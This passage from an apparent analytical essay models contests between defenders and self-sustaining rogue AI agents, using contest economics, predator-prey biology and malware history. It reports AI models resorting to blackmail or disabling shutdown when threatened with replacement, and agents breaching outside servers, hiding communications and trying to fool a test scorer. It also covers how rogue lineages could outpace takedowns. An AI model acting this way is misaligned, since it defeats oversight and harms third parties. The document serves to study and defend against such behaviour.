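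This is evidence that a threat of replacement can make a model behave worse, at least in a scenario designed to leave it few other options. How a model would behave outside a test is less clear. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Models may resist more when they believe the threat, or they may behave better when they believe somebody is watching. Either would make ordinary tests a poor guide to what a rogue agent would do.

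Palisade's shutdown experiments of 2025 came closer to testing the life-dinner principle. Palisade gave models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown so they could finish, and one did so in as many as 97 percent of runs. Models were more likely to interfere when Palisade also told them that they would never run again after a shutdown.

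The task and the shutdown were the same with or without that sentence, so adding it resembles raising the stakes from a dinner to a life. Models resisted more when they had more to lose, and no copy had to be deleted for this to happen. But the sentence might also have evoked stories in which a machine fights for its survival, or suggested that the researchers wanted the model to resist.

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a simpler explanation for much of the resistance. The models had one instruction to finish the problems and another to allow the shutdown, and it may have been unclear which took priority. When the researchers specified that the shutdown did, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 stopped interfering. Palisade later found that some other models still interfered despite clear instructions, so unclear priorities cannot explain every case.

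If confusion explains most of the resistance, developers can reduce it by writing clearer instructions. This would help much less with a rogue agent, because the agent would probably still have any tendency to finish its task that it had learned in training, and defenders trying to stop it couldn't tell it that the task no longer mattered.

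## How hard are defenders pushed to respond?

Defenders choose how much effort to put into fighting rogue AI, so their stake affects their effort more directly than a fox's stake affects its own. But each defender responds to what it thinks it stands to lose, which may be a small part of the total harm. A single incident can also raise that stake suddenly.

### A contest of effort

Economists often model such choices with the Tullock contest, which Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. Each side chooses how much effort to make, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The loser does not get its effort back.

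Let *V1* and *V2* be the prizes, meaning how much better off each side is if it wins than if it loses, and let *x1* and *x2* be their efforts. Side 1 chooses *x1* to maximise:

V1 × x1 / (x1 + x2) − x1

It should keep adding effort until one more unit gains only as much as it costs, which happens when V1 × x2 = (x1 + x2)². For side 2, the same condition is V2 × x1 = (x1 + x2)². Together these mean that the two efforts are in the same ratio as the two prizes, and that:

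effort of side 1 = V1² × V2 / (V1 + V2)²

side 1's chance of winning = V1 / (V1 + V2)

Suppose winning is worth 4 to the defenders and 1 to a rogue agent that can plan ahead. The defenders put in an effort of 0.64 and the agent 0.16, so the defenders win 80 percent of the time. The side with more to lose tries harder and usually wins, much as the life-dinner principle predicts, without either side having to evolve.

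However, the cost of effort matters as much as the prize. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) shows that efforts and odds depend only on the ratio of each side's cost per unit of effort to its prize. Halving a side's costs therefore has the same effect as doubling its prize. If effort costs the agent an eighth of what it costs the defenders, perhaps because it runs on stolen computing power, its prize of 1 is equivalent to a prize of 8 at the defenders' costs. The agent then wins two thirds of the time, although it has only a quarter as much at stake as the defenders. Players can also differ in how much they get out of each extra unit of effort. Dari-Mattiacci (2013) calls this strength and distinguishes it from motivation, which is all that the life-dinner principle compares.

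A bigger stake does not always lead to escalation, either. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, found that both sides try harder when the underdog's prize grows, but that the underdog tries less hard when the favourite's prize grows. The formulas above give these figures when effort costs both sides the same:

| Defenders' prize | Agent's prize | Defenders' effort | Agent's effort | Defenders' chance of winning |
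|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 67% |

If defenders are already ahead and an incident convinces them that they have more to lose, the agent's best response is to do less. If the agent is ahead because its effort takes few resources, the same incident makes both sides try harder.

These results depend on Tullock's formula, in which a defender who does nothing is certain to lose to an agent that makes any effort at all. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1989 that success could instead depend on the difference between the two efforts, with quite different results. A defender who does nothing would then sometimes win. In one simple version, an extra hundredth of a unit of effort never raises the chance of winning by more than a quarter of a percentage point. With prizes of 4 and 1, neither side would make any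 effort, and each would win half the time. A formula based on the difference might be more realistic for a firm that expects many rogue agents to fail by themselves.

### How much should one firm spend?

A firm setting its security budget faces many possible attackers, most of whom will not adjust their plans to that one firm. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Gordon and Loeb proposed a simpler model for this case that treats attack as a fixed risk. A firm that spends nothing has a probability *v* of a breach, and a breach costs it *L*, so its expected loss is *v* × *L*. Spending *z* lowers the probability to *S(z)*. The firm should choose the *z* that minimizes its expected total cost, *S(z)* × *L* + *z*.

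Suppose a firm has a 10 percent chance of losing $1 million, for an expected loss of $100,000, and that every $20,000 it spends halves the chance of a breach. The first $20,000 saves $50,000, the second saves $25,000 and the third saves $12,500. The firm does best by spending about $36,000, which lowers the chance of a breach to 2.9 percent. If halving the risk took only $5,000, it would spend about $19,000, because it would soon have little risk left to remove. If halving the risk took $60,000, it would spend about $12,000, and if it took more than about $69,000, the firm would spend nothing.

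In all of these cases, the firm spends at most about 37 percent of its expected loss. Suppose the risk of a breach falls with spending z as S(z) = v × e^(−kz), where v is the starting risk and *k* measures how effective spending is. If a breach would cause a loss L, the best budget is ln(k v L)/k. As a share of the expected loss, v L, this is ln(x)/x, where x = k v L. This share peaks at 1/e, or about 37 percent, when x = e. Gordon and Loeb proved that the same ceiling holds for two classes of breach function, one of which has exactly this shape for any given starting risk.

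They left open whether the ceiling was universal. In 2006, Jan Willemson showed that it isn't by constructing a breach function that met their conditions but under which a firm should spend up to 50 percent of the expected loss. When he relaxed the conditions slightly, that share could get arbitrarily close to 100 percent. For example, suppose that $90,000 would eliminate the firm's risk, and that each dollar removes an equal part of it. Every dollar then saves about $1.11, so the firm should spend the whole $90,000. The ceiling does hold whenever each additional dollar cuts the remaining risk by no larger a percentage than the previous dollar did.

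Removing a rogue lineage may not meet that condition. Deleting 19 of its 20 copies might only delay its return by a few days, because the lineage survives until the last copy is deleted. The final part of the budget could therefore be worth much more than the rest, and a firm that stopped at 37 percent could waste most of what it had spent.

### When somebody else bears the harm

The firm in the example counts only its own losses. Suppose a breach would also let an agent use the firm's servers to attack other people, bringing the total expected harm to $1 million. The best budget for everyone together is now about $102,000, but the firm still does best for itself by spending $36,000. It can judge the risk correctly and still spend too little, because it has no reason to pay for benefits that go to others.

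Dividing a stake among many defenders has a similar effect, because their combined effort depends on the largest single stake rather than the total. Suppose that the defenders' prize of 4 in the Tullock contest is split among ten firms with 0.4 each, and that removing the agent protects all of them. Each firm weighs its own effort against its own 0.4. Together they make only as much effort as a single defender with a prize of 0.4, about 0.08 instead of 0.64, and their chance of winning falls from 80 percent to 29 percent. If one firm instead has half of the total stake, it makes all the effort, and the defenders win two thirds of the time.

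*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin et al., 2019) studied 220 customers of an internet provider whose household devices had caught Mirai, a program that takes over cheap connected devices and uses them to attack others. Emailing the owners had no observable effect compared with not contacting them. When the provider cut off customers' normal internet access and explained why, 92 percent of infections were gone within 14 days. The infections had mostly affected other people until the cut-off made them a problem for the owners too.

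Between 58 and 74 percent of Mirai infections disappeared even where nobody notified the owners, probably because restarting a device removes the malware from its memory. An AI agent that saved itself to a television box's storage could survive a restart, so fewer of its copies would disappear without deliberate cleanup.

Internet providers could do a lot about infected devices. In an OECD study of the sources of spam email, van Eeten and colleagues (2010) found that the networks of 50 providers contained around half of all infected machines worldwide. But a provider that cuts off customers with infected devices has to deal with their complaints, while most of the benefit goes to people on other networks.

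Defenders don't necessarily spend too little in total. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), Anderson and colleagues estimated that the network of infected computers behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million. The world probably spent more than a billion dollars on preventing spam. They concluded that society should spend less on measures such as antivirus software and more on catching criminals. A company that buys a spam filter keeps most of the benefit, whereas catching spammers helps everyone who gets email. Spending on defense against rogue AI could become similarly lopsided, with plenty of money for protecting individual firms and little for hunting the rogue agents.

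Rewards could change how hard defenders respond. Díaz-García and colleagues study a coordinator that can change how much each of its subordinates gains from winning but can't give them orders. Suppose two defenders compete for a bounty of 4, and each receives a share in proportion to its effort. Each then makes an effort of 1, and a rogue agent with a prize of 1 does best by not competing. This keeps the rogue agent out, but the defenders make a total effort of 2 to protect something worth 4. A single defender would make an effort of only 0.64 and still win 80 percent of the time.

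### Before and after Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how quickly one firm's stake can change. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, some of which were impossible. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated for the evaluation group METR, found that roughly 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service, which they had turned into a message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

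OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network and using the package service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
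| 5–7 July | An outage, and signs that agents had administrator access to the package service | Took the service offline, fixed known flaws and resumed testing |
| 19–20 July | Suspicious use of internal credentials, then evidence of a link to Hugging Face | Stopped ExploitGym, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages |
| 23–25 July | Further results of the investigation | Shut down the family of models most involved and stopped all training of the main one |

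The agents could already reach the internet in May and had administrator access to the package service in June. So OpenAI might have taken some of its July measures earlier if it had thought they were worth the disruption. By 20 July, it had much more to lose from letting the tests continue. It knew that another company had suffered a serious intrusion, and agents had also taken over one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

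But staff had also learned more, and the two effects are hard to separate. Leaders cannot respond to a warning they never hear about, however much is at stake. OpenAI also began stopping ExploitGym after the alert on 19 July, the day before it linked its agents to Hugging Face, so harm to an outside company cannot explain its first steps. It may explain some of the later, more expensive ones.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. This omission is more consistent with OpenAI thinking the stakes were low than with it lacking the means to monitor the tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

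Afterwards, OpenAI accepted much more disruption to its work. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. In June, the on-call staff had let the test continue, but OpenAI's new rule is that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

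Hugging Face had to respond because it was the victim of an attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI tools helped it detect the intrusion, and that other AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. In a Tullock contest, letting a defender do the same work with a quarter of the resources would have the same effect as making its prize four times as large. But the first commercial models that Hugging Face tried refused to analyse the attack, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. The attackers were running with reduced safeguards, so rules meant to make attacks harder had briefly made defence harder instead.

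### Looking for more cases

Anthropic was not involved in the attack, but OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to look for similar behaviour by its own models. Two days later it began searching its roughly 141,000 test runs, as Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents. The earliest dated from April, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. They had therefore been under no pressure to respond.

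Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of runs, one of which contained a fourth intrusion, from January. The company found these runs in August while gathering records to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

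The second search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as the first, even though the fourth intrusion did not seem worse than the others. It mattered because it showed that the first search could miss intrusions. Defenders can therefore increase their effort because they have become less sure of what they know, even without a new attack.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since a misconfigured test had connected Claude to the real internet. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had acted recklessly and explained away evidence that their targets were real. Better isolation is the main remedy for an operational failure, but correcting the models' behaviour also requires different training. Defenders who stop investigating once they find a plausible cause may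 fix only part of the problem.

METR (2026) also made an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The model had created fake identities to submit the code, according to Arghire (2026) in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*.

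### Why a self-sustaining population would be different

These cases show that companies can respond quickly and at considerable expense once they recognise harm. They are much weaker evidence of how defenders would cope with a rogue population that sustained itself, because OpenAI launched all of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. More agents joined the message board when OpenAI started new batches on 10 and 11 July, and activity fell after many runs ended on 12 July. Nobody can work out from these cases how fast a lineage would grow or what share of takedown attempts would succeed.

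OpenAI was also in an unusually good position to respond. It controlled the agents' hardware and had a large stake in the outcome, so it did not have to wait for other firms. If a lineage were spread across thousands of stolen servers and television boxes, most of the owners would have little at stake. They would be more like the ten firms in the Tullock contest, or the Mirai victims who did nothing after getting an email.

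Even under these conditions, stopping the agents would not have reversed everything they had done. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found a signing key and other material that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used it to create new administrator credentials. The new agents benefited from this material even though they were not descendants of the earlier ones. Defenders therefore have to remove what agents leave behind as well as the agents themselves.

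Anderson argues that anything that culls groups of rogue agents will favour the most persistent ones, and cites the message board that OpenAI's agents rebuilt in July. The case does not show that deletion selected for persistence, because the agents that built the new board had not survived the first cleanup. The new board did look like an adaptation to a defence, since it stored messages in folder names instead of in files. OpenAI says that the agents' model had trained while the first board existed, so training may have taught it to look for such channels. The agents may instead have worked out the method afresh.

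### What defenders can do that predators cannot

Defenders can change the environment in which they hunt, whereas a fox cannot fill in every burrow in its territory. OpenAI eventually removed the package service from its research environment and temporarily blocked all outgoing traffic from the sandboxes. Agents that had become good at exploiting the service could no longer use that skill there.

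OpenAI also helped other defenders by reporting the flaws its agents had found to JFrog, which makes the package service, and helping test the fixes. Such sharing partly makes up for each firm's weak incentives, because when one firm has a strong reason to find a fix, the rest can adopt it with little effort.

A developer can even change its opponent through training. Anthropic reports that in a simulated version of one of the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain the improvement, but is cautious about how far the results apply outside a simulation. Retraining also does not change a copy that has already escaped with the old weights.

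Unlike predators, however, defenders can abandon a defence because it is working. The firm that spent $36,000 lowered its risk of a breach from 10 percent to 2.9 percent. In the same model, a firm that starts with a risk of 2.9 percent does best by spending nothing, even if spending is just as effective. A manager who sees few breaches and mistakes 2.9 percent for the firm's risk without the spending would therefore cancel the budget, and the risk would return to 10 percent. Foxes can also lose speed once it stops being useful, but that takes generations, while a firm can cancel a budget almost immediately.

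## Do such races end in stalemate?

Some arms races settle into a stalemate, but others cycle, end in extinction or stop when one side gives up. A steady success rate does not prove a stalemate, because both sides may still be improving quickly and the number of rogue copies may be growing. Nobody has reported a self-sustaining rogue AI population, so the evidence comes from biology, simulated programs and a computer worm run by people.

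### Running to stay in the same place

The Red Queen race is named after a character in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place". The biologist Leigh Van Valen introduced the idea to evolutionary theory in 1973, but he was trying to explain extinction rather than races between two species.

Van Valen plotted how long groups of related species lasted in the fossil record. If a group starts with 1,000 genera and 10 percent of those remaining die out every million years, 900 are left after one million years and 810 after two, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Most of Van Valen's curves were roughly straight, although mass extinctions were an exception, according to *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (Occam's Typewriter, 2010). So a genus that had lasted 20 million years was about as likely to die out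 as a new one.

This is strange if adaptation makes species better at surviving. Van Valen argued that much of a species' environment consists of other species, which are adapting too. When one species does better, its neighbours do worse, and over time the gains and losses roughly cancel. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues note in *Running with the Red Queen* (2014) that critics have questioned how well the fossils support a constant extinction rate, but that the idea of continual adaptation has been hugely influential.

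In Van Valen's version, a species can keep pace with its enemies for millions of years and still die out, because keeping pace only stops its risk of extinction from rising.

Brockhurst and colleagues distinguish three patterns that such races can follow. The last column of the table adds a possible equivalent for rogue agents.

| Pattern | What decides an encounter | Example in nature | Possible equivalent for rogue agents |
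|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Which side has more of something | Newt toxin and snake resistance | More computing power for hiding and for searching |
| Chase | How closely the attacker matches a victim that can change in many ways | Crossbills' bills and the pine cones they open | Agents keep moving to new kinds of hiding place |
| Fluctuation | Whether a few genes match | Freshwater snails and parasitic worms | Old disguises return when defenders stop looking for them |

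In a fluctuating race, being common is risky. Suppose a lineage has two disguises and defenders can look for only one at a time. They look for the more common one, so copies with the other disguise survive and multiply until that disguise is more common. The defenders then switch, and the first disguise recovers. Both sides keep changing, but neither ends up with anything better than it had at the start.

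Brockhurst and colleagues expect continual races mainly where selection is about equally strong on both sides. They cite the life-dinner principle as a reason many predators and prey may not sustain such a race, except when the prey is dangerous.

### Constant odds at rising speeds

McLean and colleagues show in their second model how escalation can continue while the capture probability *p* stays the same. Running speeds in each species follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the faster animal wins each encounter. Let *d* be the predators' lead, which is their average speed minus the prey's. The difference in speed between a random predator and a random prey animal then has an average of *d* and a standard deviation of √2, because the two variances add up. The predator wins if the difference is above zero, so:

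p = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The effect of a small further gain in speed is the slope of this function:

change in p per unit of speed = e^(−d²/4) / (2√π)

| Predators' lead (d) | Capture probability (p) | Effect of a small further gain |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| −1 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
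| 0 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

A small increase in speed changes *p* by the same amount for both species, but predators raise it and prey lower it. When one side is far ahead, a little extra speed barely changes *p* for either. So which side gains ground depends on how much a change in *p* affects each side's lifespan, which is the selection strength from the first model.

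A simplified combination of the two models shows how the race settles. Assume that both species respond equally fast to selection of the same strength. The gap between them then stops changing when selection is equally strong on both. In the earlier example, where each predator attacks once per unit of time, other causes kill both species at the same rate and *b* (predators' sensitivity to missed meals) is 0.1, this happens at:

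p = √(0.1 × prey per predator)

With equal numbers of predators and prey, *p* settles at 0.32. With 2.5 prey per predator it settles at 0.5, and with 5.8 it settles at 0.76, where the average predator is one standard deviation faster than the average prey. Selection is stronger on predators when *p* is below the value where it settles, so *p* rises, and stronger on prey when *p* is above it, so *p* falls.

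Both species can keep getting faster while the predators' success rate stays the same, so the results of hunts alone wouldn't reveal the change in speed. If both gain 0.01 standard deviations of speed per generation, they will be ten standard deviations faster after 1,000 generations, and predators will still catch 76 percent of the prey they attack.

With ten prey per predator, the formula gives a *p* of 1, so nearly every attack succeeds. Prey do not catch up. Most die of something other than predation, so selection on them can never exceed 0.1 in this example, however many attacks succeed. Selection on predators has no such limit and reaches about 13 when *p* is 0.05. This is why McLean and colleagues found predators that almost never failed but no prey that almost always escaped.

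The model rules out near-certain escape for rabbits because hunger keeps foxes from falling hopelessly behind. Defenders don't starve, so the model gives no reason to rule it out for a rogue lineage.

### When escalation becomes too expensive

Greater speed has no drawbacks in McLean and colleagues' model, so nothing stops the animals from getting faster. Experiments with bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them, show what can happen when improvement does have drawbacks.

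*Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* (Koskella and Brockhurst, 2014) describes a race between the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and the phage Φ2 that lasted about 450 bacterial generations. The first 200 to 250 generations were a classic arms race. A mutation that made bacteria resistant spread through their population, and then a mutation that overcame the resistance spread through the phages. Over time, the bacteria came to resist more kinds of phage, and the phages came to infect more kinds of bacteria.

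Then both sides levelled off. Different types of bacteria and phage kept replacing one another, but the newer types were no longer better overall.

The main reason appears to be that resisting more phages slows a bacterium's growth. The bacteria resisted infection by changing surface molecules that they also needed for other things. If each new resistance slowed growth by 3 percent, ten together would slow it by 26 percent, so a bacterium that resisted only the currently common phages would outgrow one that resisted them all. Phages that can infect many types of bacteria also seem to grow more slowly.

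*What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* notes that some of the populations contained bacteria that resisted every phage, and phages that could infect every bacterium. These bacteria and phages did not take over, but their existence is evidence against the other possible explanation, that the two sides had run out of useful mutations.

The environment can also change the pattern. When the same bacteria and phages evolve in soil, where nutrients are scarcer and resistance reduces the bacteria's fitness more, selection fluctuates from the start. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues, in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, found that selection shifted away from fluctuation when they gave the microbes more nutrients. A successful infection kills the bacterium whether nutrients are plentiful or scarce, so the kind of race changed even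 though the bacterium had just as much at stake in each infection.

Many laboratory races don't last long enough to fluctuate. In early experiments with *E. coli*, the bacteria evolved resistance once or twice before the race stopped, and the phage overcame it at most once. Many different mutations can make bacteria resistant by removing or altering the molecule a phage attaches to. The phage needs a much more specific change, because it must attach to the altered molecule or to a different one. *The Zoetrope effect in phage evolution* calls this outcome "host victory" and cites an estimate that one phage would need more than seven years to produce a suitable mutant.

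The phage does not always lose, though. Koskella and Brockhurst point out that the early experiments used strains long kept in the laboratory, which may have limited what they could evolve. In a later experiment with *E. coli*, a long arms race began only after a phage had evolved a way to attach to a different molecule on the bacterium's surface.

Defenders of computers can sometimes do what the bacterium does, as when OpenAI removed the package service that its agents had been exploiting. But a bacterium in these experiments faces only one kind of phage, which has few ways in. A company's network has many ways in, so a rogue agent that loses one route might only need to find another.

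Biologists can tell escalation from fluctuation by testing organisms against opponents from other times. *Bacteria–phage (co)evolution is constrained in a synthetic community across multiple bacteria–phage pairs* explains that escalating bacteria should resist phages from the past better than phages from the future. Defenders could run a similar test by keeping old versions of their tools. If last year's tools catch this year's copies of a rogue AI as well as they caught last year's, the copies have probably not become better at hiding, even if they have changed in other ways.

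### Programs that fight their ancestors

A race between programs has shown both steady improvement and cycles. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game from 1984. The programs, called warriors, share one simulated memory of 8,000 cells. Each tries to be the last one running by making the others crash, for example by overwriting their code.

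A run started with a single warrior program. In the first round, GPT-4.1 mini wrote and edited new programs, and a search procedure kept the ones that fought best against that warrior. The winner joined the list of opponents, so a new program in the second round had to fight both earlier warriors, and the list grew by one each round. The search kept successful programs of many different kinds, because it did much worse when it kept only the single best one.

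Kumar and colleagues measured how well a warrior coped with unfamiliar opponents by the share of 317 human-written warriors it beat or tied, which they called its generality. Warriors evolved against a single opponent gained little generality. In a separate test, they evolved one program against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, these specialists could beat or tie 96 percent of those warriors, but a typical specialist managed only 28 percent on its own.

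Evolving warriors against a growing list of opponents worked better. Across 96 runs with different starting warriors, average generality rose over the rounds. One of the evolved warriors beat 80 percent of the human-written ones. Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code stayed as varied as before. Programs that started many parallel threads tended to do best because an opponent had to stop every thread to kill them, and a lineage with many copies has a similar advantage.

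The warriors' behaviour changed less and less from round to round, partly because of the experiment's design, so the slowdown doesn't necessarily mean they were approaching a stalemate. The second opponent doubles the number of enemies a new program has to face, while the twentieth adds only about 5 percent. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that some slowing was to be expected for this reason.

They also counted cycles in which one program beat a second, the second beat a third and the third beat the first. There were 77 percent fewer cycles when programs trained against up to ten past winners than when they trained only against the latest. A program that only has to beat the latest winner can lose the ability to beat older ones, so old tactics start working again.

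Forgetting also helps explain the fluctuations in bacteria, which lose defences because keeping all of them takes too many resources. Defenders of computers can often keep an old detection rule with few resources, so rogue agents might find it harder to reuse an old disguise. This would be less true if each rule caused false alarms that somebody had to investigate, because defenders would then have a reason to drop rarely used rules.

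Digital Red Queen still differs substantially from a race between agents and defenders. The old warriors never changed, so only one side was adapting at any time, and the experiment cannot show where the success rate would settle if both sides could respond. The warriors also did no planning themselves, since the language model edited them and the search selected which to keep.

### Conficker's 50,000 addresses a day

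Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, led to an escalation between its makers and the people defending against it. Each of the millions of infected machines generated a list of 250 domain names every day and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's makers could work out the same list in advance, and they needed to register only one of the names to take control.

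Defenders worked out the list too. In February 2009, Microsoft announced a coalition of security companies, researchers and domain name authorities that would register or block the names before the attackers could use them. At an illustrative price of $10 each, buying 250 names a day would cost $2,500 daily.

The worm's creators responded within about a month with a new version. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, who analysed the worm for the research institute SRI International, found that this version would choose from 50,000 domain names a day, spread over 110 top-level domains, including national ones. Buying all of those names at $10 each would cost half a million dollars a day. The defenders instead persuaded the organisations that run the top-level domains to block the names, which meant coordinating across more than a hundred countries and territories.

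Escalation also made the worm harder for its creators to use. With the old version, one registered name was enough to reach every online machine. Each machine running the new version tried only 500 of each day's 50,000 names, so one name would reach about 1 percent of the machines. To reach 63 percent in one day, the creators would have needed about 100 names that the defenders had failed to block.

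The new version could also bypass the contest over domain names, because infected machines could pass updates directly to one another. The defenders mostly kept control of the domain names, but in April 2009 the authors used this direct channel to install a program that sent spam and another that sold fake antivirus software. That was the last known update.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found that nearly a million machines were still infected with the worm six years later, even though the attackers had abandoned them. Defenders had kept control of the domain names all that time, because anyone who took over a name they let go could have gained control of the machines.

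The Conficker worm could not write its own updates, so it stopped adapting when its developers stopped writing them. A lineage of rogue agents might not need people to update it, so defenders could not count on it to stop adapting if its developers lost interest.

### Does the faster side win?

Conficker's creators and their opponents each took weeks to respond to the other's moves. Biologists have found that the side that responds faster comes out ahead in some arms races but not in others, depending on what the two sides are competing over.

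In some relationships, the slower side does better. Suppose two species of poisonous butterfly would both be safer with the same warning pattern, because birds would have only one pattern to learn, but each would benefit more if the other species were the one to change. If one of them evolves quickly, it may adopt the other's pattern before the other has changed at all, and the slower species then gets the larger benefit. Bergstrom and Lachmann named this the Red King effect in 2003.

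Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) found in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* that evolving slowly can help a population in some cooperative relationships, depending on the payoffs and on how long the relationship lasts. When one side's gain is the other's loss, evolving slowly does not help, and a population does better in the long run if it has shorter generations, more frequent mutations, stronger selection or larger numbers.

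Their model of conflict explains why. Each population has two possible strategies. The first population wins when the strategies match, and the second wins when they differ. The losing population would do better to switch, but it has to wait for a mutation that makes the switch possible. Once that mutation spreads, the other population is losing and has to wait for a mutation of its own.

If useful mutations always spread, a population that waits half as long for them as its opponent is ahead two thirds of the time. In small populations, some useful mutations disappear by chance, which reduces the advantage. For two populations of 50 with the standard strength of selection in Veller and colleagues' examples, the faster one is ahead 64 percent of the time, according to their formula for rare mutations.

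Veller and colleagues mention the rabbit running for its life as one reason selection might be stronger on one side. Their result therefore supports the second half of Dawkins and Krebs's argument, that stronger selection helps a side get ahead. It leaves open the first half, that having more to lose makes selection stronger, which McLean and colleagues dispute. It also assumes that other things are equal, so it does not conflict with the cases in McLean and colleagues' second model where shorter generations were not enough to put a species ahead.

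The reasoning about mutations also applies to response times. Suppose defenders need two days to counter each new trick, and a rogue agent needs six days to get around each new defence. The defenders are then ahead for six days out of every eight. This is a Red Queen race with no final winner, though defenders could spend less time behind by responding faster. But a lineage may still be able to spread during the two days they are behind.

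Takedowns leave little room for the Red King effect, because there is no outcome that both sides would prefer to a fight. Extortion leaves more room. A hospital and an agent that has locked the hospital's files might both prefer a ransom to the loss of the files, but disagree about the amount. The side that is slower to give way could then get the better deal.

### When takedowns keep working but copies multiply

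McLean and colleagues keep population sizes fixed in their model, so a constant *p* means a stalemate. But a rogue lineage could grow or shrink while *p* stayed the same.

Suppose that a lineage would double every five days if nobody tried to remove it, which is broadly in line with Anthropic's estimate that a worm built on small models would take days to double. Its growth rate is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 5, or 0.139 per day. This already takes account of copies that stop for other reasons, such as unpaid bills. If each copy faces *h* takedown attempts per day, the lineage grows at:

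growth rate = 0.139 − p × h

If half of takedown attempts succeed (*p* = 0.5), defenders have to make about 0.28 attempts per copy per day, or one attempt on each copy every three and a half days, to hold the number of copies level. At the same *p*, the lineage still doubles every 18 days if defenders make 0.2 attempts per copy per day, and halves about every 11 days if they make 0.4.

| Takedown success (p) | Attempts per copy per day to hold numbers level | Attempts per day for 1,000 copies |
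|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.15 | 150 |
| 0.76 | 0.18 | 182 |
| 0.50 | 0.28 | 277 |
| 0.24 | 0.58 | 578 |
| 0.08 | 1.76 | 1,763 |

A lineage that loses 92 percent of its encounters with defenders can still grow if they find its copies too rarely. Defenders who reported only their success rate would appear to be winning easily, even while the lineage grew.

A standoff is also fragile if defenders have a fixed capacity. Suppose they can make 100 removal attempts a day and half succeed, so they remove 50 copies a day. A lineage of 361 copies produces about 50 new ones a day, so its size stays the same. If it starts with 300 copies, defenders remove them faster than it can replace them, and it dies out in about 13 days. If it starts with 400, it doubles in about 17 days, then grows faster still and escapes the defenders' control.

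This calculation assumes that defenders can always find a copy to attack. The last few copies would probably be much harder to find than the first few hundred, so defenders might make fewer attempts as the lineage shrank. A small lineage could then survive in places where nobody looked, and its numbers might settle at a low level. Growth would also slow eventually, because a lineage can only run on machines that it can reach and that are powerful enough.

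Defenders who are ahead only part of the time have to remove copies faster during that time. If takedowns fail completely for two days out of every eight, defenders have to remove copies at a rate of 0.185 per copy per day during the other six to keep the number of copies level from one cycle to the next. If takedowns worked every day, a rate of 0.139 would be enough.

### How a race with rogue agents could end

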